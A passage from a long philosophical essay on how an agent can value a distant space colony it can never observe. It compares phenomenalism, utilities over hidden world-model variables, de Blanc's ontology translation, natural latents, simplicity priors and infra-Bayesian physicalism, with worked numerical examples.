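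Bolender's version requires even more. Ayer held that if his telephone turned into a flowerpot, it would still have been a telephone until then, so a modest amount of experience can establish what was there. Bolender imagines a godlike voice that correctly predicts a series of absurd experiences, such as finding hamsters at control panels inside people's heads, and then announces that no physical object has ever existed. He concludes that only the complete set of sensory facts could put any physical claim beyond doubt. Even a visitor who spent years in the colony would have only a small part of that set, and nobody could ever collect the rest.

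Pelczar (2022), in *Phenomenalism*, develops the theory at book length. According to Riley (2023), in *Michael Pelczar, Phenomenalism*, Pelczar constructs an "ideal space time" with enough ideal observers to occupy every possible point of view. This is about as strong as the appeal to a hypothetical observer can get. Of the many possible worlds of this kind, Pelczar picks the one our world would most probably belong to, judging by how similar their regularities of experience are. But a world with witnesses to a thriving colony and a world with witnesses to a dead one can match ours equally well in everything seen from Earth. To know which is closer to ours, we have to know what our world is like at the colony.

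Riley objects that the ideal observers don't explain why different people in the same position agree about what they see, which is one of the things Pelczar wanted them to explain. He also thinks that phenomenalists never needed ideal observers, because an apple and the corresponding possibility of sensation are one thing under two descriptions. Phenomenalists may therefore use physical words whenever convenient. It is then harmless to describe the visitor's eyes and air supply in physical terms, and the visitor adds nothing to a world model that already contains the colony.

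Phenomenalism does limit which hidden variables can matter. Pelczar imagines two theories, one with "zeta particles" and the other with "omega waves", and supposes that no logically possible observation could favour one over the other. He holds that they describe the same physical reality, as two map projections describe the same Earth, so nobody could coherently prefer a universe of zeta particles to one of omega waves. The colony's fate is different because people in the colony can observe it.

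### Places with nobody in them

Suppose the ship carries only seeds and spores, and nobody is within sight of its forest by the time it has grown. If we add up the scores of actual observers, a living forest and bare rock both score 0. An ecosystem with animals can score higher, because a fox that sees and acts has a predictive state just as a person does, and Mill included other sentient beings among those who share the possibilities of sensation. The ecosystem would then count only through animals such as foxes, so a planet covered in moss would still score 0.

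We can score the moss by imagining how a visitor would judge it. This approach suits beauty especially well, since much of what people value in a landscape is how it would look to someone standing there. But the score depends on the visitor's senses, size and position. A canyon may be dull to an animal that navigates by smell, and a planet that looks drab from orbit may be beautiful under a microscope. We have to choose these traits, and weight the visitors if we use more than one, and the observations we are trying to score don't determine either choice. The approach has a further problem for people who value a place because no mind has ever disturbed it, since the visitor would disturb it.

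A more serious problem is that the experiences someone would have are not always good or bad in the way that actual experiences are. Anyone who fell into a volcano would be in agony, but an uninhabited volcano hurts nobody. A visitor to the dead colony might suffocate, but that is no reason to score the colony lower than an equally lifeless planet with breathable air. Pelczar accepts that there could be a world physically identical to ours in which nobody ever has an experience. That world would have all our waterfalls but no pain. A utility function that counts possible views but only actual pain therefore needs information about whether anyone is there.

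The visitor can also see the settlers' faces but not feel what they feel. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that traditional phenomenalists have to treat other people's feelings as complicated patterns in their own experience, and regards this as a decisive objection. Pelczar can avoid the objection by including everyone's experiences from the start. We would need to do the same for the colony, scoring the settlers by their own experiences and using visitors only to score the landscape around them.

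### What home's model has to contain

How much home's model has to contain depends on whose observations count.

| Whose observations count | What home needs beyond its own predictions | Can it separate a thriving colony from a dead one? | What it leaves undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| People at home | Nothing | No | Nothing, but only because it ignores the colony |
| The settlers | Who exists and what each can expect to observe | Yes | How to score places with nobody in them |
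| A chain of observers, with their scores added up | The same, for every post | Yes | Preferences about how the fates of distant places are related |
| A chain of observers, with their records pooled | Joint probabilities for places that never share news | Yes | Anything that no post can see |
| An imaginary visitor | The visitor's senses and location, and physical conditions there | Yes | Which visitor to use |
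| Pelczar's potentials for experience | The potentials themselves, on both sides of the horizon | Yes | How to weigh possible experiences against actual ones |

One advantage of relying on the settlers' observations, rather than valuing the colony's physical state directly, is that their possible observations, like those of people at home, stay the same when physicists change their theory. Wheat will look the same to the settlers whether it consists of particles or fields. If the people at home adopt a new theory, they won't have to work out again what counts as a good harvest, but they will have to work out which parts of the new model represent the settlers.

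## Utility defined over hidden variables of a world model

To score the colony by what the settlers observe, people at home need a world model that includes the settlers. With that model, they could score the colony's condition directly instead of the settlers' observations. A thriving colony would score 100 even though nobody at home will ever learn its fate.

People often want things that they may never be able to check. In a later review of *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth gives the example of someone who pays to have their name on a plaque that a spacecraft will carry out of the solar system. If a technician takes the plaque off just before launch, the customer may never find out, but still hasn't got what they wanted. We usually think of utility as something we will know later, but Wentworth notes that the mathematics of expected utility doesn't require this.

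A reader of *Belief in the Implied Invisible* described a sealed box that tortures a person for 50 years and then destroys all the evidence. The reader could not interact with the victim, just as they could not interact with Yudkowsky's lost photon, but still had a strong preference against the box.

### Values that nobody has to work out

Wentworth models a person as an agent who maximises expected utility over a network of causally linked variables, most of them hidden. The agent can calculate only the expectation, but wants utility to be high for the true values of the hidden variables. Wentworth imagines an AI that tries to learn someone's values by asking them to rank possible worlds from pictures. In some of these worlds, a genocide is under way in a country that the pictures hardly show. The person overlooks it, but gives a low rank to any world whose pictures include mass graves.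 The AI may conclude that the person prefers genocides to be hidden. If people at home ranked possible worlds by what their telescopes would show, they would make a similar mistake about the colony.

Nobody can work out the true value of every variable. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) point out in *Embedded Agency* that an agent is smaller than the world it is part of, so it can't store an exact model of everything. Wentworth borrows a solution from programming. A short program can define an infinite list, and the computer works out only the entries that somebody asks for. A world model can likewise consist of rules for filling in details on demand. People at home can then ask whether the colony's water will last without picturing any individual settler, although their model implies that the settlers and their grandchildren will exist.

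The same trick works for values. Suppose that utility is a sum over many parts of the world:

U = f₁(X₁) + f₂(X₂) + f₃(X₃) + …

If a decision affects only X₃, the agent needs to compare only f₃(X₃) under each option. For example, Wentworth values the happiness of a random person in Mumbai but never has to think about that person, because hardly anything Wentworth does has a predictable effect there.

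### What choices reveal

This also means we can't infer such values from someone's behaviour. If none of an agent's choices affects X₇, the agent behaves the same way whatever f₇ is. Someone who cares deeply about the people in a galaxy 30 billion light years away will act the same as someone who doesn't care about them at all, unless that galaxy is indirectly relevant to their choices.

Choices about the colony reveal more, because the launch affects it. But they reveal only a product of value and probability. Suppose that two officials, Mara and Tomas, have to choose between the sturdy ship and the cheap one. Mara values a thriving colony at 100 and accepts the engineers' odds of success, 0.9 and 0.1. Tomas values a thriving colony at 200 but believes that half of all ships vanish at the horizon, which lowers the probabilities to 0.45 and 0.05. The sturdy ship costs 1, so their scores are

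Mara: 0.9 × 100 − 1 = 89 for the sturdy ship, 0.1 × 100 = 10 for the cheap one

Tomas: 0.45 × 200 − 1 = 89 for the sturdy ship, 0.05 × 200 = 10 for the cheap one

They will agree about every ship they have to approve. No report will ever show which of them is right about the ships, whereas if they were arguing about bridges, they could wait and see how many fell down.

### The problem of ghosts

Values defined over a model's hidden variables inherit any mistakes in the model, so a wish for happy ghosts refers to nothing if there are no ghosts. Wentworth calls it a type error to talk of one's values "actually being satisfied", because the values are defined inside a model and the satisfaction is supposed to happen outside it.

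Wentworth finds two intuitions convincing but hard to combine. The first is that people value the actual state of the world, not their estimate of it. The second is that they value people, trees and other large-scale objects, and did so long before anyone had heard of quantum fields. So a complete physical description can't be the direct input to their values, and some of these objects may turn out not to exist.

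The **pointers problem** is the problem of specifying which features of the world, or of someone else's model, correspond to the hidden variables in a person's model, and what "correspond" means. Wentworth was considering an AI that helps a person whose model is worse than its own. The AI may predict wrongly if it plans with the person's model, but its own model may lack the variables that the person cares about.

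Wentworth thinks there is sometimes a good answer. Trees form a pattern that recurs all over the Earth, and examining one teaches us about the others. Even an alien with very different concepts could notice this pattern. "Colony" seems more like "tree" than like "ghost", since people on Earth can visit settlements on nearby planets and learn what thriving ones have in common. But knowing whether this particular colony thrives would not help anyone on Earth predict anything, and in that respect its thriving resembles the happiness of a ghost.

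### Utility without complete worlds

Some of the difficulty comes from assuming that a utility function must take a complete physical description of the universe as its input. Abram Demski calls this assumption "reductive utility" and criticises it in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (2020). On the reductive view, a world is a full arrangement of whatever physics treats as basic, and a utility function gives each world a number that a computer could calculate to any desired precision. To score the colony, such a function would have to start from quarks and contain its own detectors for people and happiness.

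Demski prefers a framework named after Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker, in which the agent assigns probabilities and utilities directly to events. An event is anything the agent can think about, such as "the colony thrives". Tables and chairs have the same standing as quarks, because the agent infers all of them from experience. There need not be any complete worlds, since it may always be possible to describe an event in more detail. The utilities only have to fit together. If events A and B exclude each other, then

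U(A or B) = [P(A) · U(A) + P(B) · U(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)]

Suppose the sturdy ship has a 0.45 probability of founding a thriving colony with forests and a 0.45 probability of founding one without, and Mara assigns these outcomes utilities of 120 and 80, respectively. "The colony thrives" then has a utility of (0.45 × 120 + 0.45 × 80) / 0.9 = 100. Mara could divide the forests further into oak and pine, but she doesn't have to finish dividing before choosing a ship.

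Demski's framework also allows preferences that no finite check could settle. In one example, an agent earns 10 if it ever presses a button and −10 if it never does. No program can calculate this utility from a full record of the agent's days, because a record with no press so far may still contain one later. But the agent can easily estimate it and update the estimate each day. Suppose the agent starts with a 1/4 chance of pressing on the first day, 1/8 on the second and so on, which leaves 1/2 for never. Its expected utility is 0. After one day without a press, the chance that it ever will falls to 1/3 and the expected utility to −3.3. After three days without a press, they are 1/9 and −7.8. In the same way, people at home could hope that the settlers' descendants never die out, whereas a value based on their own observations would have needed a deadline.

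In a review below the essay, Kosoy doubts that anyone needs uncomputable utilities and thinks we should understand computable ones first. Kosoy agrees that reductive utility is a poor fit for agents who may revise their theory of physics, but finds only a hint of a solution in the Jeffrey–Bolker framework. The framework doesn't specify the language in which the agent describes events, or how observations should change the utilities. For example, "the colony thrives" is an event in today's language, and an agent who adopts a new language needs a rule for restating it.

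### Translating values into a new model

De Blanc offers such a rule for small models, the one that matched up the four-cell and five-cell corridors. Each model has a finite list of hidden states. For every action x, a table Tˣ gives the probability of each next state, and another table, A, gives the probability of each observation in each state. The old model (subscript 0) and the new one (subscript 1) have the same actions and observations.

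The method looks for a map φ that turns each new state into a probability distribution over old states. The utility of a new state s is then the average utility of the old states t that it maps to:

U_new(s) = Σ φ(t | s) · U_old(t)

De Blanc wants φ to depend only on the structure of the two models, not on how their states are labeled. If the models have the same structure, φ should match them exactly, and if their structures are nearly the same, it should match them nearly exactly. To measure this, de Blanc adds a second map, ψ, from old states to new ones, and tests how well each model can be used to predict the other's behavior. For example, one can predict the effect of an action in the new model by translating the current state into the old model with φ, applying the old model's rules, and translating the result back with ψ. If the maps are good, this prediction is close to the one given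 by the new model's own rules.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures the difference between two distributions:

D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(i) · log₂ [P(i) / Q(i)]

It is 0 when P and Q are the same and grows as Q gives less probability to things that P makes likely. De Blanc uses a model's own probabilities as P and the translated ones as Q. Adding up the divergences for every state gives the total cost of a pair of maps:

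cost = Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ ψT₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣψ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁ψ)

The method sums over all actions and chooses the φ and ψ that minimize the total. De Blanc calls it ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models.

### A colony with three states

A very small model of the colony is enough to test the method. One step of time covers the whole voyage.

| State now | Next state after sending the sturdy ship | Next state after sending the cheap ship | What home observes |
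|---|---|---|---|
| In contact | Thriving 0.9, perished 0.1 | Thriving 0.1, perished 0.9 | Reports |
| Thriving | Thriving | Thriving | Silence |
| Perished | Perished | Perished | Silence |

Suppose that physicists replace this model with one that has the same structure but calls its states 1, 2 and 3. State 1 produces reports and the other two produce silence. The sturdy ship leads to state 2 with probability 0.9, and the cheap ship leads to state 3 with probability 0.9. If φ matches state 2 with "thriving" and state 3 with "perished", every translated prediction is exact and the cost is 0. If φ swaps them, the translated odds for each ship are reversed, and each reversal costs

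0.9 × log₂ 9 + 0.1 × log₂ (1/9) = 0.8 × log₂ 9 ≈ 2.54 bits

The swap adds about 10.1 bits in total across the two ships and two directions of translation. The method therefore recovers the right labels, and the ships keep their scores of 89 and 10. It can distinguish two states that predict the same observations because it compares the transitions between hidden states as well as the observations.

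However, only the odds determine which label each state gets. Suppose the new theory had instead revealed that sturdy ships usually lead to a state in which everybody dies. The method ignores names, so it would match that state with "thriving" without penalty, and the agent would go on buying sturdy ships. A richer model could describe what happens in each state, such as births and harvests, but this extra structure would have to outweigh the 10 bits.

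Suppose that in both models the two outcomes are equally likely whichever ship the agent sends. The correct map and the swap then both score 0, where lower is better, so the method favours neither. (A compromise that matches each silent state half with "thriving" and half with "perished" would score 8 bits.) De Blanc's program improved maps in small steps from random starting points, so chance would decide whether the agent ended up valuing living colonies or dead ones. This does no harm while the odds stay even, because under either map each ship has an expected value of 50 before subtracting its price. It would matter if someone later designed a better ship and the agent kept the map it had picked by chance.

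A small change to the models breaks the tie. If a thriving colony has some chance of dying out at each step while a dead one stays dead, a map that swaps the two states would have dead colonies coming back to life. Only the correct map then incurs no penalty.

The outcome is worse if the new model has only one silent state. An agent might adopt such a model to save memory, since the distinction between the two kinds of silence never improves its predictions. Let r be the probability that φ gives to "thriving" when it translates the silent state. The new model's own rules are easy to reproduce from the old model, so the whole cost comes from trying to reproduce the old rules from the new model. For each ship, the cost is

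D(p ‖ r) − log₂ r − log₂ (1 − r)

where p is that ship's chance of success and D(p ‖ r) compares the odds p and 1 − p with r and 1 − r. The last two terms arise because a thriving colony should stay thriving and a dead one should stay dead, but the new model can't keep them apart. Adding up both ships, the cost is lowest at

r = (2 + 0.9 + 0.1) / 6 = 1/2

and comes to about 5.1 bits. The silent state is then worth 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 = 50, whichever ship led to it. The sturdy ship scores 49 and the cheap one 50, so the agent saves its money. The method doesn't preserve the old expected values in other cases either. If both ships had succeeded with probability 0.9, r would have been 3.8/6, or about 0.63.

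The method also cannot represent the case where nothing in the new model matches an old state. The probabilities in φ must add up to 1, so every new state translates into some mixture of old ones. If ships vanish at the horizon in the new model, so that its only silent state is empty space, the method still gives that state a value of 50. Similarly, if someone stopped believing in ghosts and used this method, it would assign some of the value of happy ghosts to a world without ghosts.

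In a review posted under *The Pointers Problem*, Kosoy suggests a way to avoid translating the agent's values afterwards. The agent starts with a coarse model that contains the things it values and leaves most other details open. Every theory it considers must come with an interpretation that maps each of the theory's detailed states to a state of the coarse model. The agent can learn new physics without losing its values, because the interpretation of any theory of particles or fields must specify which arrangements count as a thriving colony.

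If the coarse model doesn't specify the odds, the agent's hypotheses could include two versions of a theory with one silent state, one in which the state means "thriving" and one in which it means "perished". The agent would have to assign each version a prior probability, and no evidence would change their relative probability. Kosoy leaves open what an agent can learn when hypotheses differ in ways it can't observe.

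### Concepts that are sure to carry over

Wentworth and Lorell look for hidden variables that are certain to have a counterpart in other people's models, rather than translating between two given models. In their setup, two agents, Alice and Bob, agree on the joint probabilities of two observables, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different hidden variables.

Wentworth and Lorell call Alice's hidden variable a **natural latent** if it meets two conditions. Under **mediation**, X₁ and X₂ are independent once we know the hidden variable, so it accounts for everything they have in common. Under **redundancy**, we can work out the hidden variable from either X₁ or X₂ alone. The temperature of a gas in equilibrium meets both conditions, at least approximately. Suppose X₁ and X₂ are the detailed states of two well-separated portions of the gas. We can work out the temperature from either portion,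 and once we know it, we learn nothing more about one portion from the motion of the molecules in the other.

The translation theorem assumes that Bob's hidden variable also satisfies mediation. Given that, Alice can be sure that hers is a function of Bob's if and only if hers is a natural latent. Redundancy is enough because both X₁ and X₂ contain the value of Alice's variable. Bob's variable captures everything X₁ and X₂ have in common, so it must determine Alice's. Redundancy is also necessary because Bob could use X₁ or X₂ as his hidden variable. Either choice trivially satisfies mediation, so Alice's variable must be a function of each.

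The conditions need to hold only approximately. In one of the paper's examples, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails was more common, and does the same with another 1,000 flips. The two batches nearly always give the same result, and knowing one result leaves an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about the other. The theorem guarantees that the coin's bias determines the result to within about 0.12 bits.

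Natural latents don't always exist. An exact one requires X₁ and X₂ to share some fact with certainty and to be otherwise independent. When one exists, scientists can use it to keep a concept usable under a later theory, provided the later theory makes the same predictions about X₁ and X₂ and explains how they are related.

### Whether the colony's fate qualifies

The colony's fate leaves many traces. Let X₁ be the settlers' archive and X₂ the lights of their cities as seen from a neighbouring galaxy. Suppose that the colony is equally likely to thrive or perish, and that each trace is independently misleading 1% of the time. Mediation then holds exactly, because the traces are independent given the colony's fate. Redundancy nearly holds, because either trace reduces the uncertainty about that fate from 1 bit to about 0.08 bits. By the same bound as in Carol's case, any hidden variable that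 Bob uses to explain both traces must determine the colony's fate to within about 0.16 bits. The colony's fate is therefore an excellent natural latent by this standard.

But both traces lie beyond the horizon. The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob agree about the joint probabilities of X₁ and X₂, and two people on Earth might agree only about what people on Earth can observe. If Bob thinks everything vanishes at the horizon, he expects no archive and no lights, so the theorem doesn't apply.

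We could instead let X₁ and X₂ be the records of two observatories on Earth after the last report. Alice and Bob agree about those records, but redundancy fails because neither record reduces the 1 bit of uncertainty about the colony's fate. Bob can take the first observatory's record as the hidden variable, which trivially explains whatever the two records have in common, but Alice could not recover the colony's fate from this model.

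The theorem doesn't require Alice or Bob to observe X₁ and X₂. If both accept the same engineering and expect the same kinds of archives and city lights beyond the horizon, Alice's variable carries over even if they disagree about quarks. The failure comes from disagreement about what is there, not from the distance.

Alice and Bob could also agree on what "thriving" means by looking at settlements near home, where they can check school registers and harvest figures. The word's meaning, much like that of "temperature", should then survive changes in physics. So the colony avoids the worst version of the ghost problem, because people at home know what they are hoping for. But natural latents give them no reason to believe that Bob's model has left out a colony that is really there.

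### Letting the prior decide

If the known laws hold everywhere, the sturdy ship scores 89 and the cheap one 10. If ships vanish when they cross our horizon, no colony ever exists, so the sturdy ship scores −1 and the cheap one 0. The better choice depends on which model is true, and since no observation at home can help to decide that, we have to rely on our prior over the models.

If q is now the probability that ships persist, the scores are 90q − 1 and 10q, as they were when q was the chance that dark energy fades. The threshold is still 1/80, so people at home should buy the cheap ship only if they are almost 99% sure that ships vanish. The margin is wide because the stakes are large, not because of evidence about the horizon.

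Yudkowsky argues in defence that a law under which ships vanish is an extra complication, which a reasonable prior penalises. *The Fabric of Real Things* describes the statement that a ship doesn't blink out at the horizon as "true, but not testable". Even if the vanishing law needs only one extra bit, it gets half the prior weight of the ordinary laws, so q is 2/3 and the sturdy ship leads by 59 to about 7. One reader of *Belief in the Implied Invisible* asked whether a passenger on the ship should worry that the Earth will blip out of existence on the way. A passenger who adopted the vanishing law and centred it on the ship would have to say yes, and would disagree with people at home about which of them would disappear.

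Another reader argued that nobody interacts with their future self either. Hunger leads people to bring about a well-fed person later today, and compassion leads them to bring about a happy person somewhere else, so the reader saw no essential difference between decisions with visible and invisible effects. One practical difference is that people eventually find out if they keep misjudging what their future self will enjoy, but never find out if they misjudge what happens beyond the horizon.

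Critics reply that a simplicity prior is less objective than it looks, because it depends on the choice of programming language. In *Probabilities are not the right concept* (2026), David Matolcsi imagines a language with Bigfoot built in, where a very short program can describe the laws of physics plus Bigfoot in the next room. Defenders usually answer that the choice of language changes the prior by at most a fixed factor, and that people who start with different languages will eventually agree given enough evidence. Matolcsi objects that a person deciding whether to open the door to that room has only limited evidence.

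The objection is stronger for the ships, because even unlimited evidence at home could not offset the effect of the choice of language. In a language that made the vanishing law seven bits shorter than the ordinary laws, q would be 1/129, and the cheap ship would be better.

Matolcsi also considers defining probabilities by bets. The value of money depends on how events turn out, so Matolcsi instead imagines betting with happy planets that appear far away and have no connection with Earth. Someone who is indifferent between a planet appearing if it rains and a planet appearing with probability 0.1 gives rain a probability of 0.1. This method works well for rain but is harder to use for the vanishing law. If that law were true, a planet placed beyond our horizon would vanish too, so nobody could win anything by betting on the law. A planet inside the horizon could eventually reveal the answer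 to people on Earth, and then the two models would no longer make the same predictions.

Wei Dai takes a more radical view in *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* (2009). A prior is supposed to represent total ignorance, but any particular prior contains some information, such as the choice of programming language, and it is hard to say where that came from. Dai considers four accounts of what the weights on possible worlds might mean. The first three treat them as beliefs about which world is real, beliefs about which of many real worlds one is in, or degrees of reality. Dai finds these arbitrary and leans towards the fourth, on which all possible worlds are real and the weights measure how much one cares about each. Such weights are arbitrary too, but people may be entitled to arbitrary values.

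On this account, it is not a problem that the prior decides which ship to buy, because the prior is part of what people at home value. Mara and Tomas would no longer be disagreeing about a hidden fact. Each multiplies a weight by a utility and gets the same product, and no further fact determines how much of that product is belief and how much is concern.

A reader of Dai's essay objected that if nothing makes one prior correct, we might as well choose one in which everything turns out as we wish. Someone could then send the cheap ship and give all the weight to worlds where cheap ships do well. Someone replied by asking whether people who came to believe that all possible worlds are real would start buying lottery tickets. If they would not, they already care more about worlds with simple laws, where the settlers need a ship that holds together after the last report.

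## Value attached to computations wherever they run

In 2021, Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel proposed infra-Bayesian physicalism, a theory that attaches value to the computations the universe carries out. On this view, a settler's life is a computation in which a mind takes in what happens to it and produces thoughts and actions. People on Earth can want that computation to run even if no sign of it will ever reach them.

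### Why computations

Under Kosoy's 2019 theory, an agent could value only differences that its own experiments might reveal. In the interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, Kosoy told Filan that the newer theory has no such limit. Under that theory, someone who cares about a person's suffering can prefer that the universe not run the computation corresponding to that suffering.

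The theory should also avoid ontological crises. Physicists may replace particles with fields, but a program that multiplies 7 by 9 is the same program under either theory, so values defined over programs and their results never need translating. The agent must still work out which programs run according to each new theory, and Kosoy and Appel give a general rule for this.

They considered the alternative from the previous section, in which every theory comes with an interpretation in terms of a fixed coarse model. They worried that this makes absurd theories too easy to specify. Once a theory has to define paperclips, it takes only a few more bits to add that a constant of nature doubles whenever all the paperclips are red.

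Describing the world from an observer's viewpoint causes a similar problem. Kosoy asked Filan to imagine someone throwing a towel over an AI's camera. If the AI states its hypotheses in terms of pixels, the hypothesis that physics changes when every pixel is black is hardly more complicated than ordinary physics. A physicalist hypothesis instead describes the whole universe without giving the agent a special place in it, and the agent then looks for where its own program is running and with what inputs. For physics to depend on one camera, the hypothesis would have to specify that camera among everything else in the universe, which would make it more complicated.

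The same reasoning counts against the law under which ships vanish at our horizon. That law needs only a few extra bits if it can reuse a location already in the hypothesis, but a physicalist hypothesis contains no such location, so the law would need the full 34 bits or so to pick out the Milky Way. This helps the case for the sturdy ship, although the 2021 work did not define a simplicity prior for physicalist hypotheses, and any such prior would still depend on the choice of programming language.

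### One settler, one question

A single program can illustrate the theory. Suppose it represents a settler, Ines, who has lived through a particular fifty years in the colony and is deciding whether she would make the voyage again. Her answer is yes or no. Only the colony could run this program.

- **Γ** is the set of possible results, here {yes, no}. With more programs, each member of Γ would list a result for every one of them.
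- **2^Γ** is the set of all subsets of Γ. A subset α records what physics has settled, by listing the results that are compatible with everything that physically happens. If α is {yes}, the universe has run the program and the answer was yes. If α is {yes, no}, nothing that ever happens depends on the answer, so the program has not run.
- **Φ** is the set of possible physical histories. Each theory of physics can supply its own.

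The agent's loss function, which is a utility function with the sign reversed, takes as its input a pair (y, α), where y is the program's result and has to belong to α. There are four such pairs:

| Result y | Settled by physics, α | What happens | Home observes | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | {yes} | Ines lives and would go again | Silence | 100 |
| no | {no} | Ines lives and regrets going | Silence | −20 |
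| yes | {yes, no} | Ines never lives, but would have said yes | Silence | 0 |
| no | {yes, no} | Ines never lives, but would have said no | Silence | 0 |

The utility function can assign different utilities to "run with result yes" and "not run" because they are different inputs. Home's observations, which are the same in every row, are not part of the input.

### The bridge transform

Kosoy and Appel get α from a theory of physics with a rule they call the **bridge transform**. The idea is that the universe runs a program if the physical world would have looked different had the program's result been different.

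Suppose the colony has an archive that records Ines's answer if she lives and is blank if the colony is dead. A hypothesis, Θ, is a joint belief about results and physical histories. It allows two combinations for a living colony, (yes, archive records yes) and (no, archive records no), and two for a dead one, (yes, blank) and (no, blank).

The bridge transform attaches a set α of results to each combination of a result and a physical history. It requires that replacing the result with any other member of α, while keeping the physical history the same, gives a combination that Θ also allows.

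1. In the living colony, try α = {yes, no} when the archive says yes. Changing the result to no gives (no, archive says yes), which Θ forbids. So α has to be {yes}, and the program has run.
2. In the dead colony, try α = {yes, no} with a blank archive. Changing yes to no gives (no, blank), which Θ allows. So it is possible that the program has not run.

In symbols, a distribution ω over triples (y, α, φ), where φ is a physical history, belongs to the bridge transform of Θ if y is always in α and

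pr[χ · (s × id)ω] ∈ Θ for every function s from Γ to Γ

Here s × id replaces y with s(y) and leaves the rest unchanged, χ discards any case where s(y) is not in α, and pr drops α from the triple.

When the ship might fail, the physical histories for the two answers overlap. With the sturdy ship, there is a 0.1 probability of a blank archive whichever answer Ines would have given. The probability that her program runs is then at least

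d = ½ Σ |P(φ | yes) − P(φ | no)| = ½ (0.9 + 0.9 + 0) = 0.9

For the cheap ship, d is 0.1. If we set aside the −20 and value Ines's life at 100 whatever she answers, the ships score 89 and 10, as they did with hidden variables. Earth's records add nothing to the sum because they don't depend on her answer.

The "infra-Bayesian" part of the name means that the agent represents uncertainty with a set of probability distributions rather than one, and judges each plan by the worst distribution in the set. The agent needs a set because it must be able to leave a program's result completely open. If Θ made it certain that Ines would have answered yes, changing her answer would contradict Θ even when the archive was blank, and her program would count as run in a dead colony. Similarly, an agent can't be certain that 7 × 9 = 63 unless something in the universe computes it.

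The bridge transform still needs a physical model that includes the colony. If home's model has only one silent state, that state is the same whatever Ines would answer, so the model can't show that her program runs. De Blanc's translation method failed on the same model.

### Why more could never be worse

The 2021 version also has a strange restriction, the **monotonicity principle**, which requires that running more programs never makes things worse. If α is contained in α′, then

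U(y, α) ≥ U(y, α′)

The table violates this principle, which requires an unhappy life for Ines (utility −20) to be at least as good as no life (utility 0).

The restriction arises because the bridge transform can show that a program runs but never that it doesn't. In the dead colony, α = {yes} also passes the test, since α has no other member to change the result to. Kosoy told Filan that any description of physics might be a coarse summary of a finer one. For all the agent knows, something smaller than quantum fields encodes many suffering people.

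Suppose a ship is so badly supplied that Ines would live but regret the voyage. Launching it scores −20. Keeping it in dock ought to score 0, but the agent plans for the worst case, in which her unhappy life is running somewhere anyway. Staying in dock therefore scores −20 too, and the agent has no reason to cancel the launch for her sake. More generally, adding another world beyond the horizon could never be bad, however miserable its inhabitants were, and destroying everything would always be the worst outcome.

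Kosoy and Appel found this odd. They suggested that people may not be perfect physicalists, that something may be wrong with the formalism, or that we should perhaps accept the consequences.

*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) removes the restriction by changing the bridge transform. The new version starts with every distribution the old one allows, then keeps only those in which α is as large as possible, so that no program runs unless the hypothesis requires it. A final step restores some discarded distributions so that the result is still a consistent belief. For the dead colony, only α = {yes, no} is left. Keeping the badly supplied ship in dock now scores 0, and the agent cancels the launch.

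The drawback of this repair is that making a hypothesis more specific can add new possibilities, which never happened under the old transform. An agent that knows nothing about how a program is connected to physics becomes confident that the program isn't running. If it then learns the program's result, it has to conclude that the program is running, which it had ruled out. This could be a serious problem for distant galaxies, because our models omit nearly everything about who might live there, and an agent with such a model could become confident that nobody does.

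### What nobody has proved

We also don't know whether physicalist agents would learn to act well. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* calls the lack of a connection to learning theory the biggest hole in the framework. There are no bounds yet on the agent's regret. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* concludes that even for infra-Bayesian agents in general, the guarantees we can prove are "pretty weak".

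Kosoy expected that a simple guarantee could be proved for cases where the agent can easily find out by experiment which universe it is in. Such a guarantee wouldn't help with the colony, because no experiment on Earth can distinguish a universe where ships still exist after crossing the horizon from one where they vanish at it.

The definitions so far cover only finite sets of programs and histories, and nobody has shown that either bridge transform is the only reasonable one. *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* extends the 2021 version to quantum physics but describes the framework as "still somewhat tentative". Several of the paper's proofs use the monotonicity principle, so they would need checking or replacing under the new version.

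### Identical colonies

The set α records whether a program has run, but not how many times. Exact copies therefore count only once, so a colony identical to one elsewhere adds no value.

Counting identical computations only once rarely matters for ordinary settlers, because two groups of people on different planets would soon have different experiences and so be different computations. But suppose the settlers are software, and two ships carry the same program and feed it the same inputs. If both succeed, their total value is 100, not 200. If each ship independently has a 0.9 chance of success, at least one succeeds with probability 0.99, so the second ship adds 9 to the expected value instead of 90. It is still worth sending at a cost of 1, but only in case the first ship fails.

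Kosoy defends this by arguing that there may be no fact about how many copies exist. Two servers in different rooms running the same AI look like two copies, and presumably remain two if we move them into the same room. But it is unclear how many copies run on a single computer that calculates every byte twice to guard against errors, or on one with thicker wires.

Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, argues that copies count separately. If they didn't, there would be nothing wrong with copying a brain in severe pain, since this would create no additional pain. To show how to count experiences, he considers a conscious computer made of copper wires, with every component split lengthwise by a sheet of insulation. The split makes it possible for the two halves to compute different things, so he counts two computers and two experiences, even while the halves remain side by side.

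By this test, thicker wires don't create a second mind, and neither does calculating each byte twice and merging the results after every step. Two circuits that run independently for long enough do create one. This answers much of Kosoy's challenge, but some cases in between are still awkward. Bostrom concludes that there can be a fractional number of identical experiences if the insulation between the circuits leaks at random.

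### A universe that already contains every colony

Counting copies once has a much larger effect if the universe is infinite. Tegmark (2003), in *Parallel Universes*, assumes that space is infinite and that matter is spread fairly evenly, with random starting conditions that give every possible arrangement some chance of occurring. Every finite arrangement then occurs somewhere, infinitely many times. Tegmark estimates these distances:

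| Nearest exact copy of | Distance in metres |
|---|---|
| You | 10^(10²⁹) |
| Everything within 100 light years of here | 10^(10⁹¹) |
| The whole observable universe | 10^(10¹¹⁵) |

For comparison, the edge of the affectable universe is about 1.6 × 10²⁶ metres away.

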